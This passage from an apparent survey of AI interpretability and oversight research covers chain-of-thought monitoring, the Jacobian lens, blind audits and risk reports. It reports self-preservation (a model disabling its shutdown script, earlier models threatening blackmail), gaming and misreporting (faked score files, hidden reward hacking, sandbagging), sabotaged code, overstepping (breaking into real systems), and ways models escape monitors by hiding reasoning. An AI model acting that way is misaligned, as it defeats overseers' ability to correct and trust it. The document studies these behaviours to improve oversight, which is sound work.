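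Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%, but largely because it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%, which showed, without a full account of the model, that the earlier score was misleading. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

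Sometimes the team could explain a behavior without examining the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, occasionally disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems, which looked like self-preservation. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This is good evidence about the cause in this case, though not about every motive the model might have.

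Some readers thought DeepMind was giving up too much. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one argued that people rarely make important discoveries by asking which work will be useful within ten years, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, made the most detailed case for carrying on. Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information and may suggest a wrong picture, whereas a proper debugger shows the programmer many mistaken assumptions at once. Gao also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future systems if people know why it works, because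 otherwise nobody can tell when it will stop working.

Gao argues that the ambitious programme does have a way to measure progress. For example, researchers can replace a feature's activations with those that its explanation predicts, and measure how much worse the model performs. On the strictest measures he knows, every existing method scores exactly zero. He concludes that the field should move towards stricter measures instead of abandoning the goal.

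Gao's evidence is a comparison of circuits. In 2022, researchers described how a small language model handles one simple grammatical task. Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and it left out the MLP layers. The weight-sparse models that OpenAI trained in 2025 perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, these are new models built to be readable. Gao next aims to build a readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. He sees this as a step towards larger models, but nobody has yet shown that the later steps will work.

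One reader objected that full understanding is impossible even in principle, because a person cannot hold that much detail in mind. Looking up only the relevant details does not solve the problem, because to be certain of an answer about one behaviour, the researcher must also show that nothing elsewhere in the network would change it. The objection is strongest when the aim is to rule out a hidden goal. It is much weaker against Gao's debugger, which only has to help people find faults.

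### Are the neurons already clean?

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gave the ambitious side an unexpected argument. In it, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons are readable as they are. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, so he is partly correcting his own work. If he is right, researchers can study a network directly, without sparse autoencoders.

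Cammarata begins with the car circuit in InceptionV1. The original interpretation was that the network stored the car feature among dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Next he looked for another reason why InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. He blames the weak tools of the time and the network's design, which made the later layers learn badly. He retrained the network with ordinary design improvements that later became common, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in the new last layer are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions stood for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network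 had a neuron for each kind. They did not have more unrelated meanings per neuron, as we would expect from superposition.

His evidence for language models is more preliminary. He estimates the following shares for Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. They are shares of "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's output, which he counts separately because each may have its own meaning.

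| What the pole responds to | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

The neurons in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues were unreadable, and Cammarata attributes the contrast to better tools and newer models. He thinks many neurons that appear to have several meanings started with one and spread to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the mixture was arbitrary.

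The percentages depend on judgement. Cammarata says they change with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as a single function. Like the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other things, such as other voyages and steam engines, so a lenient rater will find more neurons with a single function than a strict one will.

The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts Goodfire used and wants to see results for gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn on the spot. Safety research is concerned with surprising behaviour in unusual situations, where a neuron that does one thing in ordinary text may do another. The critic suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than someone could by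 just reading the prompt.

Jacob Hilton, another critic, puts our understanding of the best models below 0.01%. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because naming what a neuron responds to is different from explaining what the network computes with it. Suppose that a bank's network has one neuron that responds only to income and another that responds only to debt, and that we have labelled both correctly. We still don't know how the network combines them. It might compute income × (1 − debt), as in the earlier formula, or income − debt.

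| Applicant | Income | Debt | Income × (1 − debt) | Income − debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The first formula prefers applicant A and the second prefers applicant C. The labels are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them who gets the loan. A large language model combines far more neurons over many layers, so we could label nearly all of them and still understand almost none of the computation. Neurons with clear meanings would still be a real advance, since they would make the computation easier to work out.

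Even a small share of unexplained neurons matters if the aim is to rule something out. In a network with a million neurons, 3% unexplained means 30,000 neurons. If a hidden goal depends on 50 neurons in that network, a researcher who inspects 1,000 at random has about a 95% chance of missing all 50. The inspection could give a good estimate of how many neurons are readable and still provide almost no evidence about whether the goal exists.

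In 2025, Nanda asked whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. One reader suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Nanda doubted that this would work with what researchers currently call understanding. A feature may not match its label exactly, and the exact strengths of the features could carry information that nobody has noticed, so the part people thought they understood might still contain what they were trying to leave out.

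## Can researchers read reasoning that a model does not write down?

Reading what a language model wrote before it acted is often the easiest way to find out why it did something. Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. It is in ordinary language, takes no special tools to read and exists for almost every task. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled its shutdown script, its chain of thought gave the first clue that conflicting instructions were the cause. A chain of thought also resembles the report that Taylor and colleagues wanted a system to submit with each action, so that a less informed overseer could judge the action.

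The chain of thought should be informative on hard problems because a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a long calculation may not fit into a single pass. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read it back and continue from there. It can solve an easier problem entirely in its activations, so the text may leave out reasoning that determined the answer. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well an overseer can detect a model's misbehaviour from what the overseer can read.

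### How training can spoil written reasoning

Training can also weaken the connection between what a model writes and what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not want. The run did not contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage.

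| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored this run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it was increasing. If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. But the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end, so its chain of thought was still useful, though less than before.

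Dragan and Popa use the incident to show why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other companies have had trouble keeping to this rule. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists among the problems in Anthropic's August 2026 report that written reasoning was exposed to grading pressure.

Written reasoning may also become less informative simply because models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude result shows what the model can do, not what it usually does, and it may still write down most of its reasoning. But overseers can no longer assume that a model has to write out its reasoning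 to form a difficult plan.

Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning when asked. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not exist yet.

### The Jacobian lens

Reasoning that a model does not write down must be somewhere in its activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates some of those activations into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to output that word now or later. Researchers can then read a list of words at any layer, including words that the model never writes.

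The accompanying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives the mathematics. Let h_ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ. A small change to h_ℓ passes through the remaining layers and changes the final residual stream, both at the current token and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. Each entry states how fast one number in the final stream changes when one number in h_ℓ changes and the others stay put, like the slopes for the loan applicants. The table differs from prompt to prompt, so the researchers average it over 1,000 prompts and over positions in the text:

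J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all t′ ≥ t.

Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the position where its effect appears. To read an activation, they compute

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Multiplying the activation by J_ℓ estimates what it would contribute to the final layer. The function norm rescales the result, and W_U, the matrix the model itself applies to the final stream, turns it into a score for every token. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

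A small example shows why J_ℓ is necessary. Suppose the stream has only two numbers and the vocabulary only two words. In the final layer, the first number is the score for "ant" and the second is the score for "spider". A middle layer stores them in the opposite order. Raising the first number there by 0.1 raises the second number in the final layer by 0.12 on one prompt and by 0.08 on another, so the average effect is 1 per unit. Suppose the second number has the same average effect on the first, and there are no other effects.

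If the activation in the middle layer is (2, 0), multiplying it by J_ℓ gives (0, 2). Without the rescaling, softmax then gives "spider" a probability of 0.88 and "ant" 0.12. An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to the middle-layer activation, as though every layer stored words in the same way. It would wrongly give "ant" 0.88.

Averaging over many different texts also matters, because it picks out the concept itself instead of how the model uses it in one prompt. When the prompt is "How many legs does a spider have?", an activation for spiders may mainly make "8" more likely. Across many texts, the same activation tends to make "spider" more likely.

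### From spider to ant

Anthropic tested the lens on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens partway through the layers. This is only a correlation. The model might work out the answer somewhere else and produce "spider" as a by-product that doesn't affect the answer.

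The researchers therefore edited the activation while the model was running. They measured how strongly it pointed in the "spider" direction and in the "ant" direction, then swapped the two strengths and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, strengths of 3 and 0.2 would become 0.2 and 3. After the swap, the model answered "6".

The later layers must have taken the animal from the place that the researchers edited and looked up how many legs it has. If "spider" had been a by-product, the answer would have stayed at 8, and an edit that simply damaged the model would be unlikely to produce exactly the number of legs on an ant. The same kind of edit worked on other prompts, with one exception.

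| Edit | Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spider" to "ant" | Number of legs | 8 | 6 |
| "France" to "China" | Capital | Paris | Beijing |
| "France" to "China" | Continent | Europe | Asia |
| "Spanish" to "French" | Name the language of a passage | Spanish | French |
| "Spanish" to "French" | Name an author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| "Spanish" to "French" | Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |

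The last row shows that the model also represents the language it is reading in some way that the edit does not change. Anthropic calls the patterns the lens finds the "J-space" and compares it to a shared workspace that many parts of the network can read from. When the researchers removed the most active patterns in the J-space throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its ability to reason in several steps fell almost to zero. So the lens covers the part of the network that deliberate planning seems to need, though well-practised skills can work without it.

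### Looking for misbehaviour

Anthropic then used the lens on three cases of possible misbehaviour. One was a staged test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened to blackmail him, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", along with "leverage" and "blackmail" at the emails about the affair. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words and ran the test again, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

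As in the earlier experiment on this model's awareness of tests, the perfect score was partly due to the test itself. The new result does not show how often the unedited model would blackmail someone in a real office, because suppressing these patterns may also interfere with the model's judgement in other ways.

In another case, from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, someone asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that held the score instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures and "realistic" at the sentence where it decided to make the edit. Anthropic takes "realistic" to mean that the model probably wanted the figures to look plausible. The edited file was already evidence of cheating, so the lens helped more to explain the decision than to detect it.

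For the last case, the researchers used a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of the model's reply, even when the output looked unremarkable. It showed no such words for an unmodified model. This was the closest the lens came to finding a hidden goal, but the researchers already knew what had been planted. A goal that arose by accident in training might not produce words that are so easy to recognize.

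These cases also show how hard it would be to build an automatic alarm. The word "fake" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 recognised a staged test, when the other model was about to sabotage code, and when Claude read search results that somebody had planted to manipulate it. An alarm set off by this word would therefore also go off when a model had correctly spotted an attack.

### The limits of the lens

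The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, unless researchers extend it, and many important ideas need a phrase. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. The vocabulary contains more words than the residual stream has dimensions, so many combinations of words can add up to the same activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* deals with this by allowing only a small number of words at a time, and acknowledges that this number is somewhat arbitrary.

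According to Anthropic, the J-space holds only a few dozen concepts at once and accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside the model, so even a perfect reading of it would miss the rest. Much of the missed activity is probably harmless, such as processing grammar. But the model that continued in Spanish used knowledge that the swap did not affect, and the lens might also miss a harmful habit that training had made automatic.

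Models also have some control over what appears in the lens. When the researchers asked Claude to copy a sentence about a painting while thinking about citrus fruit, "orange" and "fruits" appeared. When they told it not to think about something, the concept appeared less strongly, but still much more than if they had never mentioned it, and "damn" and "failure" often appeared alongside it. These models could not reliably keep a thought out of the J-space when asked, though later ones may do better.

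Training can also change the contents of the J-space. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing those patterns undid most of the improvement, which is further evidence that the J-space affects behaviour. But because training can change what appears in the lens, developers who penalised a model whenever "manipulation" appeared there might teach it to manipulate people without the word appearing, as Google's penalty did with written reasoning.

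Some of the noise comes from the averaging, because a few positions in the text give very erratic Jacobians. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In early tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

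### Descriptions in whole sentences

Another approach from 2026, the natural language autoencoder, works like a sparse autoencoder but can describe an activation in sentences instead of a list of features. One language model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second model receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so leaving something important out of the description lowers their reward.

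A description can let the second model rebuild the activation accurately and still be false, because only that model has to understand it. The two models could develop a private code in which a remark about the weather stands for deception. Researchers can check for this by rewording the description without changing its meaning. If the rebuilt activation is then much less accurate, the exact wording was carrying information that a human reader would miss. The description could also include a false sentence that the second model has learned to ignore, which researchers can look for by deleting one sentence at a time.

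The more demanding check resembles the spider experiment. A researcher changes "spider" to "ant" in the description, has the second model rebuild the activation from the edited text, and puts the result back into the original network. If the answer changes from 8 to 6, that part of the description refers to something the network uses. This tests only one statement about one activation, and a one-paragraph description may contain a dozen.

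### Blind audits

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what they hoped to find. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up an audit of a model without telling the investigators what was wrong with it. One group trained the model to pursue a hidden objective of pleasing the automated graders used in training, even where the graders were wrong. Four other teams then investigated the model, and three found the objective.

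One of the successful teams had no access to the model's sparse autoencoder features, but could search the training data and control how the model's replies began. The team started a reply with what looked like a private scratchpad and a reminder not to mention something, and the model filled in what it was not supposed to mention. The team that failed could only send the model ordinary messages. Since that team had neither the training data nor access to the model's internals, its failure does not show which of the two an auditor needs.

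The researchers then compared eight techniques without the secrecy. Analysing the training data and sparse autoencoder features worked best, although keyword searches helped only people who already knew what to look for. They also had some success questioning the model while it played a character who knew the same things but had no reason to hide them.

Later comparisons have not shown a clear advantage from internal access. A December 2025 auditing game examined sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Neither questioning the models nor simple checks of their activations could consistently distinguish sandbagging from a real lack of ability. Extra training restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which could lead auditors to wrongly accuse them of sandbagging.

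AuditBench (2026) gave an AI agent different sets of tools to investigate 56 models, each with a planted behaviour that it did not disclose when asked. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that sent the models many varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own were little help to the agent, so a method can reveal the right evidence without leading an investigator to the right conclusion.

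### Anthropic's priorities in late 2026

On December 3, 2026, a year after Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly tried to fully understand how networks function, and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misbehaviour that models do not put into words, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and how their training generalises.

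Lindsey's first reason is that monitorability is declining, which makes it more urgent to develop monitors that read activations. Anthropic also needs to explain past incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. What researchers should conclude about such a model depends heavily on whether it believed its targets were real, and the transcript may not show this.

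Reading activations can help explain a case like this once someone has found it, but Anthropic found these incidents by searching text. Its broadest search covered about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Lindsey's remaining reason is that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", meaning that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team therefore wants to predict what a given kind of training will do.

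Anthropic also has to judge whether its models might have dangerous goals that nobody has noticed. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe misalignment of this kind, in the sense of misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour, is very unlikely. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models and an assessment of their alignment. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

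METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because its models' capabilities were still limited and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. However, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.
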